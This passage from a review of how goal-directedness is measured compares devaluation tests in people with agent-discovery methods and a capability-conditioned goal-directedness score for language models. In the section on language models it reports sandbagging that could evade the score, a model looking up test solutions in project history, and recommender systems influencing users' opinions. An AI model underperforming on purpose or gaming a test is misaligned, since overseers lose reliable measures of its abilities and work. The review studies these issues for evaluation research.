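| 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | Eating one until full | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | Eating one until full | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

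In every experiment, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the shock experiment, their responses to the harmless signal fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the signal that still mattered. Extra training never reliably weakened this effect. In the three experiments with rewards, the data were about four times as probable if training made no difference as if it did. The two avoidance experiments were less conclusive.

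One explanation is that people had formed habits but could easily override them. Another is that the training was too short, since a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that everyday habits took 66 days on average to form. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites. Someone who keeps pressing gets the same score whether they have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. This matters in psychiatry, where researchers had taken such persistence in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder as a sign of excessive habits, but de Wit and colleagues think poor goal-directed control explains it better.

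A third possibility is that people keep pressing because they still want the outcome. Somebody who is full of M&Ms may want to take some home, or may press because the alternative is to sit and do nothing. Two later studies that found no effect of training argued that most participants had formed habits on the first day, so further training would have had little effect. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the devaluation hadn't worked on these people. They ran a similar task with 107 students, who pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. The students then learned that one of the two would cost them money.

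Again, longer training didn't make behaviour more habitual. A statistical analysis divided the students into 71 who clearly adjusted and 36 who adjusted less, and the share who clearly adjusted was higher after three days of training (77%) than after one (56%). The students who adjusted less also rated the costly outcome as more pleasant. Across all the students, those whose ratings of the two outcomes diverged more tended to change their behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier studies and found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so ineffective devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. But they show that experimenters need to check whether each participant's wants changed before concluding that someone is acting out of habit.

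People can also fail the test because they never learned what their actions do. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* reviews 11 devaluation tests of whether drug use is a habit. Eight provided no evidence that it is. In the other three, drug users may have lost interest in the task and learned less about which response earned which reward.

### Do different tests agree?

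By Campbell and Fiske's standard, a devaluation score should agree with other measures of goal-directed control and differ from measures of other things. Psychologists often compare it with scores on the *two-step task*. In this task, a player chooses between two pictures. One leads to screen B 70% of the time and screen C 30% of the time, and the other has the reverse odds. On the next screen, the player chooses again and wins either a small sum or nothing. The odds of winning drift over time.

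Suppose the player picks the first picture, lands unexpectedly on screen C and wins. A *model-free* player, who simply repeats whatever paid off, will pick the first picture again. A *model-based* player, who uses knowledge of how the game works, will be more likely to switch to the second, since it usually leads to C. If the best option on B wins 30% of the time and the best on C wins 60%, the model-based values of the two pictures are:

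- First picture: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39
- Second picture: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51

In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) gave 18 healthy men both the two-step task and a devaluation test, which used chocolate milk and tomato juice as rewards. The men who planned more in the two-step task also adjusted more after devaluation. But the researchers had to exclude four men from the devaluation results, so the correlation is based on at most 14.

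Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, tested 28 people and analysed data from 25. In their *slips-of-action* test, participants learn which key to press for each picture. They then have to stop responding, under time pressure, to pictures whose rewards have become worthless. The score is how much more often people respond for valuable rewards than for worthless ones. It correlated at 0.43 with model-based planning. Its correlation with model-free choice was 0.17, which can't be distinguished from zero in such a small sample.

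The first result is weaker convergent evidence than it looks, because the same score correlated at least as strongly with visual short-term memory (0.43) as with the other measure of goal-directed control. When Sjoerds and colleagues separated the two parts of the score, people who planned more kept responding for valuable rewards (0.48) but were not clearly better at ignoring worthless ones (−0.12). Good memory and attention could produce much of this pattern. The evidence that these tests measure habits is weaker still. In further studies cited by de Wit and colleagues, model-free choice, which theorists had regarded as the mathematical counterpart of habit, had no relation to devaluation scores.

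### A ball in a bowl

A sunflower can't be trained to press a lever, so biologists need measures that apply more widely. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea identify goal-directed behaviour by two features they take from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the tendency to find that course from many starting points. A dung beetle shows both when it rolls its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. It keeps its direction over stones and through grass, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts.

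A researcher could test for both features by nudging the beetle 50 times and counting how often it resumes its course, then releasing it from 50 places around the pile and counting how often it gets away. But a ball in a bowl would score 50 out of 50 on similar tests, because it rolls back to the bottom after every push and reaches the bottom from anywhere inside the rim.

Babcock and McShea accept this kind of consequence. They regard a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it towards the bottom, but not as an agent. On their view, something larger than the moving object always guides it, as polarised light in the sky guides the beetle. Beetles got lost when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the sky. For Babcock and McShea, agency requires some of this guidance to come from inside the system. A swimmer carried away from the shore by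 a current moves without agency, while one who swims out to escape noisy children is an agent, because her own wants control her muscles. The bacterium *E. coli*, also an example in Lee and McShea (2020), is an agent to some degree because it controls its own flagellum.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, point out that Nagel's approach makes every process that restores an equilibrium goal-directed. They find this broad notion useful but want to distinguish kinds of goal-directedness within it. For the most advanced kind, a system must be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A person can then have a goal that is never achieved, whereas the weather has no goals of this kind. This condition concerns what happens inside the system, so counting how often a system recovers from nudges can't show whether it meets the condition.

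Changing the consequences of a behaviour is another way to rule out the ball as goal-directed. It rolls to the bottom whether there is cheese or glue there, so it would fail a devaluation test. Persistence and plasticity measure how reliably a system reaches an end when someone disturbs its path, but not whether it would stop if reaching that end became pointless.

### Changing what an action does

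*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

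Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agent and device descriptions. That method uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify an accidental success like the rock's as agency. They add that it works poorly when a system makes a single choice between two options, because describing such simple behaviour in terms of a goal doesn't make the description any simpler.

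Their main example is another mouse in a row of three squares. This one can't see the cheese, which is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. There is also ice on the floor, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Changing *p* and *q* changes what the mouse ought to do:

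| p (moves as intended) | q (cheese on the right) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

In an ordinary causal model, the mouse's decision *D* influences its position *X*, which influences whether it gets the cheese, *U*. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of these three variables, which describes how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism of *X* is the slipperiness *p*, the mechanism of *U* is the cheese probability *q*, and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule.

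Pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial changes *X* but leaves all the mechanisms alone. Moving the cheese to the left in most trials changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about this from experience. The experimenters wait until its behaviour has settled and then record its new decision rule. The algorithm for finding agents has three steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Here, the decision rule responds to both *p* and *q*, so arrows run from those two mechanisms to the decision rule.
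2. Find out which arrows reflect something the mouse values for its own sake. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops caring how slippery the floor is. Position was therefore only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to remove, so the mouse's response to *q* passes this part of the test. That response must also disappear when the mouse's decision no longer affects where it ends up, and it does.
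3. Label *D* a decision, because its rule responds in this way, and *U* the utility it serves. Decisions and utilities that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

A mouse that always went right would have no arrows running to its decision rule, and the algorithm would find no agent. Unlike MEG, the second step can distinguish an end from a means, but only among the variables in the model. If the modeller had left out the cheese, the algorithm would have labelled the mouse's position as the utility.

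Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct graph under certain conditions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can make each variable depend in any way they choose on the variables that influence it. The second condition is far easier to meet in a simulation than with a real animal. Like Amin and Singh's experiments, the algorithm assumes optimal choice, so it can't distinguish the anti-rational mouse from the cheese-seeker. It would show that the mouse's decisions depend on how they affect the cheese, but not whether the mouse likes cheese.

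The algorithm also makes outright mistakes in other cases, such as treating a person and a robot as one agent if they share a single utility. The pigeon on the omission schedule poses a different problem, because its behaviour keeps cycling and never settles into a rule the experimenters could record.

### Who has to adapt?

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat set to 18 degrees will switch the heater on when the room is at 17, the room will get colder, and the thermostat will leave the heater running. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* therefore adapts and counts as an agent.

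Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. During training, a program's policy changes if the effects of its actions change. After training, the policy is frozen and generally carries on as before, even if it works badly. So the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't. They think researchers who want to detect goal-directed behaviour should often include the creation process in their analysis, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

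Some researchers proposed a recommendation system that earns its reward from *predicted* clicks, based on a model of what the user thought before seeing any recommendations. They argued that this system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If developers fit the model to past users' clicks, those clicks already reflect how recommendations changed people's opinions. If people had reacted differently, the predictions would have been different and training would have produced a different policy. In that sense the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way, even if its policy is fixed before anyone uses it.

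Heyes and Dickinson take the opposite view about animals. Natural selection fits behaviour to its usual surroundings, so behaviour will normally look rational even when no beliefs or desires cause it. They want to know whether the individual animal's psychology is rational, which experimenters can find out only by creating unusual situations. A sunflower together with its evolutionary history might well be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' wider standard, since selection would have produced different plants if turning towards the sun had harmed them.

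The two standards suit different purposes. An evaluator should include a system's training to learn what that training has shaped the system to bring about, but has to test the finished system to learn whether it will find a new route when operators block the old one.

### A language model with fixed weights

Kenton and colleagues remark that humans are easy to test because experimenters can tell them that an action now has different effects. The same is true of a language model. Although its fixed weights might make it seem like a frozen policy, and therefore not an agent, it can read about changes in the world.

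An assistant might have two tools, one that archives files and one that deletes them. If its developer swaps their effects and updates the instructions that the assistant reads, it may start using the other tool to archive files. Kenton and colleagues' method allows the modeller to describe this with or without a change of policy. If the modeller treats the instructions as something the assistant observes, its policy hasn't changed, because the same fixed weights have responded to different text. If the modeller treats them as the way the assistant learns about a changed mechanism, its policy has changed, because the rule that connects the user's request to the choice of tool is different.

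If the developer swaps the tools without telling the assistant, it may discover the change from an error message and adapt for the rest of the session. It will start the next session with the old rule unless it has kept notes or the developer has retrained it. The model alone, the model with its notes, and the model with its developer are three different systems, so researchers should report which one they tested.

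Persistence and plasticity are easier to test. Researchers could delete the assistant's half-finished work, or start it from several different folders, and see whether it still completes the task. A capable assistant would often pass, but so would a three-line script that repeats a command until a file appears, the software equivalent of the ball in the bowl.

A devaluation test could follow Adams and Dickinson's design closely. During a session, the assistant learns that one tool finds discount codes for a shop and another finds cheap train tickets, and it uses both for a user who wants to save money. Then it reads that the shop has closed. After that, both tools return only an acknowledgement, so it can't learn anything from the results. If it stops looking for codes but keeps looking for tickets, its behaviour depends on what the codes are worth to the user.

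The human experiments suggest two controls. In some sessions, the train company should close instead, because any bad news might make the assistant work less. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did worse work when it would lead to a harmful outcome has the same ambiguity. The message also mustn't tell the assistant to stop using a tool, since it could then pass by obeying. Sjoerds and colleagues made a similar comparison by telling participants directly which pictures to ignore, which people found easier than working out which pictures led to worthless rewards.

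Finally, the researchers should ask the assistant what each tool finds and whether the codes are still useful. If it answers correctly but keeps collecting codes, the collecting looks like a habit. If it answers incorrectly, it may have lost track of the facts, and the researchers have learned nothing about what it was pursuing.

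## How can unwillingness be told from inability?

If the assistant keeps collecting discount codes because it has forgotten that the shop closed, the problem is its memory, not its goals. With most failures, it is similarly unclear whether the system was unable or unwilling to do better. For example, a language model asked to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks on a table might build a short one because it couldn't tell which blocks were tallest, or because it didn't try very hard.

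Cognitive scientists separate *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, how someone uses that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A language model may fail the same test because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible answers show the relevant competence. Lack of effort can also hide an ability, and a measure of goal-directedness has to distinguish this cause of failure from the others.

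*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Its measure, *capability-conditioned goal-directedness* (GD), is meant to take ability out of the score by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully.

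### Performance as a share of ability

Let *R* be the total reward a model earns on a task, such as the height of its tower, and let E[R] be the average over many attempts. If π is the model's policy, π₀ a random policy and Π_c the set of all policies with the same relevant abilities *c*, then

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max over π\* in Π_c of E[R_π\*] − E[R_π₀])

Suppose blocks are equally likely to be any height between 5 and 10 cm. Two random blocks then make a tower of 15 cm on average. Imagine a model that would average 17.5 cm if it made full use of its abilities, but whose towers average 16.8 cm. Its score is

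GD = (16.8 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72

A second model is worse at judging heights and could average only 17 cm at its best. If its towers also average 16.8 cm, it scores 1.8 / 2 = 0.9. The two models build equally good towers, but the second has used more of its ability. A model that does as well as it can scores 1 however poor its towers are, random behaviour scores 0, and anything worse than random gets a negative score.

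A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's ability, but an overestimate can't be detected from the score alone because it lowers the score just as lack of effort would.

### Estimating what a model could do

The 17.5 is the difficult number to obtain, because nobody can directly observe a model using all of its ability. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting each task into subtasks. They test the model on each subtask alone, then calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it did every subtask as well as it did in those tests.

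In their Information Gathering task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the matching subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. A simulation then repeats these steps 10,000 times:

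1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at the whole task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made in the subtask.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. For the random baseline, record the combined height of two blocks picked at random.

For example, three blocks might measure 9, 8.5 and 8 cm, and the simulation might draw errors of −0.6, +0.2 and +0.6. The estimates are then 8.4, 8.7 and 8.6 cm, so the simulated model stacks the second and third blocks and gets 16.5 cm instead of 17.5.

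In the other three tasks, the model divides all the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. Cognitive Effort provides the block heights, and the model only has to name an arrangement. The subtasks are listing possible arrangements, calculating the height of the lower tower, and choosing the best arrangement from a list. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers. The environment replaces the model's action with a random one 20% of the time and adds a distracting Wikipedia passage to 20% of the environment's updates. The Combined task also withholds the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks. For each task, the simulation chains the errors from all the relevant subtasks.

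### Eight models from spring 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This may have raised the scores of the smaller models, which had more runs excluded. They also left out the reasoning models of the time, which kept making up the environment's replies. Nobody seems to have repeated the GD experiments on newer models, so the scores are for models that developers have since replaced.

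Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Models often fell short because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again.

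The goal-directedness scores don't just follow success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built as well during the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others on the larger task, so they scored lower. A measure of skill would have ranked the models differently, so this is some of the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske wanted.

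The convergent evidence is weaker. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness belongs to the model and not just to the task. But all four tasks use the same blocks, and three of them use the same subtask results for listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements. If a subtask gave a wrong estimate of a model's ability, several of the model's scores would shift together. Everitt and colleagues say they would ideally use hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

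*GDM paper*, a forum post about the work, criticises the scores for being close to the maximum already, with the two best models above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. Part of the reason is that careful measuring improves the towers only slightly in these tasks. With five blocks to choose from, a model that judged heights perfectly would build towers averaging 17.5 cm. A model that measured each block once and stacked the two with the highest readings would average about 17.2 cm and score almost 0.9, even if it was capable of perfect judgement. Large differences in effort can therefore produce small differences in GD.

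This also makes it less clear that stopping early is a fault. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) points out that each extra step an agent takes to gather information costs money and time, so the best place to stop depends on those costs. The instructions for the towers mentioned no cost or limit, but a model trained to finish quickly might behave as though there were one.

### Rebuilding and remeasuring

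Everitt and colleagues compared GD with two simpler measures of persistence. In one, a model tries to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapses at a certain height, and the model can give up or start again. The other is the number of times a model measures a single block before it submits an estimate. The tenth measurement is much less likely to change the estimate than the second, so this resembles tests in which psychologists require more work for each new reward and see when people stop.

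Both measures ranked the models much as GD did, except that the three Gemini models were out of order on the falling tower and Gemini 1.5 Flash was out of order on the number of measurements. Some weaker models also got stuck measuring the same block over and over. Everitt and colleagues used medians to limit the effect of these loops, and the trend was much weaker in the averages. They accept that the number of measurements can't show whether a model is acting out of habit or making a deliberate effort.

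*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) gives another reason to distrust the number of repeated measurements as a sign of dedication. Karim and Keon gave five newer models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory. In the main version, three of the models spent between 75% and 94% of their measurements on candidates they had already tested, while Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14%. Those three would look the most dedicated by this count, but they retested less when they were given a list of untried candidates, which suggests that they had been short of ideas for what to test next. All five models ended up with a worse candidate than a simple scripted strategy did. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a statistical model that allows for such cases by making success most likely when a tendency is neither too weak nor too strong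 for the task.

The falling tower test has a different weakness, because a model's persistence can come from the software around it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) uses software that sends a model back to work up to six times if it stops before finishing the task. A model would probably rebuild more towers with this software than without it.

### Other reasons for a low score

GD measures willingness only if a model's performance on the subtasks reflects its full ability. Everitt and colleagues assume that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. Suppose a model could build towers averaging 17.5 cm but makes as little effort on a single block as on a whole tower. The simulation might then predict 16.8 cm, and the model would score a perfect 1 by building towers of that height. So GD detects when a model makes less effort on large tasks than on small ones, but not when it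 makes little effort on both.

Everitt and colleagues reply that if their assumption were false, the models would have appeared fully goal-directed, and most didn't. This shows that effort or something like it dropped in the larger tasks, but not that the subtasks drew out everything the models could do. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, although it could have taken any number of measurements, and submitted an estimate 0.2 cm out. This subtask is also the persistence test. If the number of measurements reflects motivation, then so do a poorly motivated model's errors, and the simulation will underestimate the model's ability and make its GD too high.

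A second assumption is that models understand how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and report that the models nearly always had the right idea, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one. But a model that knows the plan may still fail to carry it out. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on questions that combine a common-sense step with a mathematical one. On average, models did 29% worse on the combined questions than on the separate steps, and the drop was no smaller for models trained to reason. Non-experts solved the combined questions about as often as they solved both separate steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes the same pattern in longer tasks, where agents often get most of the individual tool calls right but still fail the task.

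*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically that a model can be perfectly accurate on single steps and still fail the whole task, because the whole task can put it in situations that the single steps never did. If a model is bad at combining steps, the simulation overestimates what it could do and makes its GD score too low. Low effort on the subtasks causes the opposite error, so a GD score is neither a reliable upper bound nor a reliable lower bound.

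Long conversations can also make models less accurate. To check whether this explained the failures, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, then asked them to build the tower. The models generally did better than on the ordinary task, so length wasn't usually the main problem, though it may have been for Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, this procedure also told the models what to do next, which could have helped a model that was bad at combining steps just as much as one that wasn't trying hard enough. A model might also fail because it is wrong about where things are, and researchers would have to look inside it to find that out.

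Many newer models have an effort setting that the user chooses, which makes it harder to say what counts as full use of an ability. A model that measures each block only once may just be following a low setting. The highest setting doesn't always give the best result either. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. When they raised the effort from high to extra high, the model solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each task only once per setting, so chance could explain these reversals. Even so, researchers can't assume that the top setting shows everything a model can do.

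### Only the goal in the prompt

GD covers only the goal stated in the prompt. If a developer has also trained a model to keep its answers short, that training conflicts with a task that requires the model to measure carefully. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, which always trade their explicit goals against background ones such as saving energy. A low score may therefore come from a model with no strong goals or from one strongly directed at a different goal.

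The forum post suggests using an unexpectedly low GD as a warning that a model is deliberately underperforming. This would work only if the model performed at full ability on the subtasks. A model hiding an ability would have reason to hide it on the subtasks too, and could then get a high GD.

A high goal-directedness score isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require an agent to limit how it pursues a goal, for example by making money without committing fraud. In the original version of a programming test that Sun and colleagues used, the correct solutions were sometimes available in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. If the goal were to pass the test, a goal-directedness score might count these lookups as fuller use of the model's abilities.

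The method also has no standard for comparison when a model chooses its own goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly.

### Does encouragement close the gap?

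With people, we often separate unwillingness from inability by changing the incentive. If a slow typist speeds up when offered a bonus, she could type faster all along. Everitt and colleagues tried something similar with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Information Gathering task, telling it either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first message improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks.

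They say that even the encouraged model was far from using its full ability. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the same model came so close to a full score on this task that they couldn't be certain it fell short. If there was a large gap, the model may have lacked some ability that it had in the simulation, or a few words of encouragement may have been too weak an incentive.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on five models. Discouraging messages, such as a warning that the task was probably too hard and that effort would make no difference, reliably reduced both the quality of the work and the effort it showed, as rated by another language model. Encouraging messages, such as a promise of $1,000, had mixed effects.

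An improvement is easier to interpret than a decline. A model that does worse after reading "why bother" may be following what it takes to be an instruction to do a quick job. An improvement at least shows that the model could do better, although the message that prompted it might also have contained useful information, such as that the user wants a precise answer.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models how interesting, valuable and challenging they found each task, and how much mastery and fear they felt. The answers fell into two groups, which the researchers call "want" and "able". Tasks that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other (a correlation of 0.66). Asking a model whether it was unwilling or unable is therefore unlikely to show which it was.

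### Four mice

GD and MEG can give very different scores to the same behaviour. The examples below use the original set-up, with cheese worth +1 and no cheese −1. A random mouse averages 0, so a mouse's GD is its average divided by the best average its abilities allow. The first, third and fourth mice can see where the cheese is.

| Mouse | Average | Best possible | GD | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
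| Sees the cheese and approaches it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Always follows a smell that is right 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.19 if the model omits the smell, 0.69 if it includes it |
| Always flees from the cheese | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first mouse's GD is 60% of the maximum, but its MEG is only 28% of the maximum of 0.69. These percentages differ because GD is a share of the available performance, while MEG is the average evidence that each move provides for the goal, and the two need not be proportional.

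The mouse that flees shows a larger difference between the definitions of MEG and GD. MEG gives it full marks because the utility function makes its behaviour perfectly predictable, whereas GD depends on success, which the mouse never achieves. Everitt and colleagues say that approaches in AI often equate goal-directedness with task performance, citing MEG as an example, but MEG can't just be measuring performance if it gives full marks to a mouse that always fails. In the version of MEG with negative scores that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, the mouse gets −0.69, which agrees with GD about its direction.

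MEG and GD disagree about the second mouse only when one measure takes the smell into account and the other doesn't. If researchers leave the smell out of their model, the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time and gets the same MEG score as the first mouse. If they include the smell, its choices are perfectly predictable and it gets the maximum score. GD depends on the same information. Researchers who didn't know about the mouse's poor nose, and assumed that it could always find the cheese, would give it a GD score of 0.6, the same as the first mouse, instead of 1.

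When the goal is cheese, GD and MEG both give zero to the mouse that always goes left, though both would give it the maximum if the goal were to go left. But if this mouse had no way of detecting the cheese, it could do no better than a random mouse, and its GD would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that GD could in theory deal with their cheese-craving stone, because it takes account of how little a stone can do. In practice, the stone's GD is undefined for the same reason. An undefined score is arguably better than the zero MEG gives a mouse that can't affect the outcome, because MEG also gives zero to a mouse that could get the cheese and ignores it.

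To measure GD, researchers must also decide what counts as an ability. Suppose the first mouse misses the cheese 20% of the time because its attention wanders. If it can't help this, then 0.6 is the best it can do and its GD is 1. If it could concentrate but doesn't, its GD is 0.6. Under Everitt and colleagues' method, researchers would test the mouse on an easier task and, if it never missed, conclude that it could concentrate. But the mouse might be able to concentrate only on easy tasks. Similarly, a language model that measures blocks carefully only when it has nothing else to do might be unable to measure them carefully when it has other things to do. If a reward made the mouse stop missing the cheese, that would be good evidence that it could concentrate on the harder task too.

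## Can goals be read from a system's internal states?

When a system's behaviour leaves its goals in doubt, looking inside the system might show what they are. If neuroscientists found a state in the mouse's brain that represented the cheese as something to get, and showed that this state made its legs move, they could tell whether the mouse was seeking the cheese or following a habit, without waiting for a trial in which the two lead to different behaviour. Brains are hard to record, but anyone who has a language model's files can record every number it calculates, change any of them, and rerun the model to see what happens.

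### Readable is not the same as used

A neural network's *activations* are the numbers it calculates while processing a particular input. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. Suppose researchers record a mouse's neurons in 1,000 trials, note which side the cheese was on each time, and train a probe on 800 of the recordings. If the probe then predicts the correct side in most of the other 200, the neurons carry information about where the cheese is.

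Even if a probe can read the cheese's location from a mouse's neurons, the mouse may never use that information. Its neurons might also carry traces of the room's temperature, which makes no difference to where it goes. A powerful probe might also work out the location from recordings that only imply it. To test whether the mouse uses the information, researchers have to change the neurons' activity so that it indicates "left" when the cheese is on the right, leave everything else alone, and see whether the mouse goes left.

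Changing a model's internal states in different ways can lead to different conclusions about how it uses them. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) studies a language model trained to play chess. Before each move, the model produces a series of silent "thoughts", activations that it feeds back to itself instead of turning into words. The model played about as well when Kshirsagar replaced these thoughts with a fixed set of numbers unrelated to the board, although many researchers assume that such a model consults its thoughts like notes on a scratchpad. Removing the thoughts did slight harm, but replacing them with zeros cut the share of legal moves from 61% to 9%. A researcher who tried only zeros might have concluded that the model relied on the content of its thoughts.

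### Labels from training

A probe for goals needs examples labelled with the right answer. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, took their labels from the way each system was made. They consider three ways of making a policy:

- Random: pick an action for each state at random.
- Dense rewards: give every state or move a random reward, then find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.
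- Sparse rewards: give random rewards to only some states or moves and almost nothing to the rest, then find the best policy.

Sparse rewards stand for simple goals that require foresight. A mouse with a small reward on every square can do fairly well by looking one step ahead, whereas a mouse with a reward only at the cheese has to find a route. A policy's goal-directedness is how much more likely one method is to produce it than another, for example

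G(π) = P(π | dense rewards) / P(π | random)

The score is higher for policies that are optimal for more reward functions. Counting those functions is impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives a probability *c* that a policy came from the reward-based method, the policy's score is G = c / (1 − c), so a policy with c = 0.8 scores 4.

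In their simplest experiment, they generated 10,000 decision problems with ten states and four actions each, and gave the classifier features of the policies. The most useful feature for recognising random policies was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies made from rewards changed state more often and could reach more states. The same features weren't good enough to distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones.

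In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, a more complex classifier did learn to separate the two. Xu and Rivera then took working taxi policies and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier's ratings barely changed. Xu and Rivera count this as evidence against the classifier, although they question the definition of incoherence used in the test.

Only their last experiment used internal states. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, on school maths problems, measuring the model's error on every token (a word or part of a word) of a solution in the "dense" version and on only one randomly chosen token in the "sparse" version. A classifier trained on the activations could also separate sparse from dense versions trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten random tokens between the two.

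This probably has little to do with goals. A sparse reward in a maze requires foresight because the mouse's early moves affect whether it ever reaches the cheese. Predicting one token of a solution requires no more foresight than predicting all of them. Because the token is random, its error is on average the same as the error over the whole solution, so both versions push the model towards the same behaviour, but the single-token version gives a noisier signal. The classifier may have learned only to detect noisy training. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that ground truth for checking their classifiers is hard to find, and that labelling policies by their training assumes part of what they want to test.

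### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behavior and the internal states of one agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid with sides of 7 to 15 cells, and asked it to reach a goal square, marked G, in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole map and chose one move at a time. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no measurable difference.

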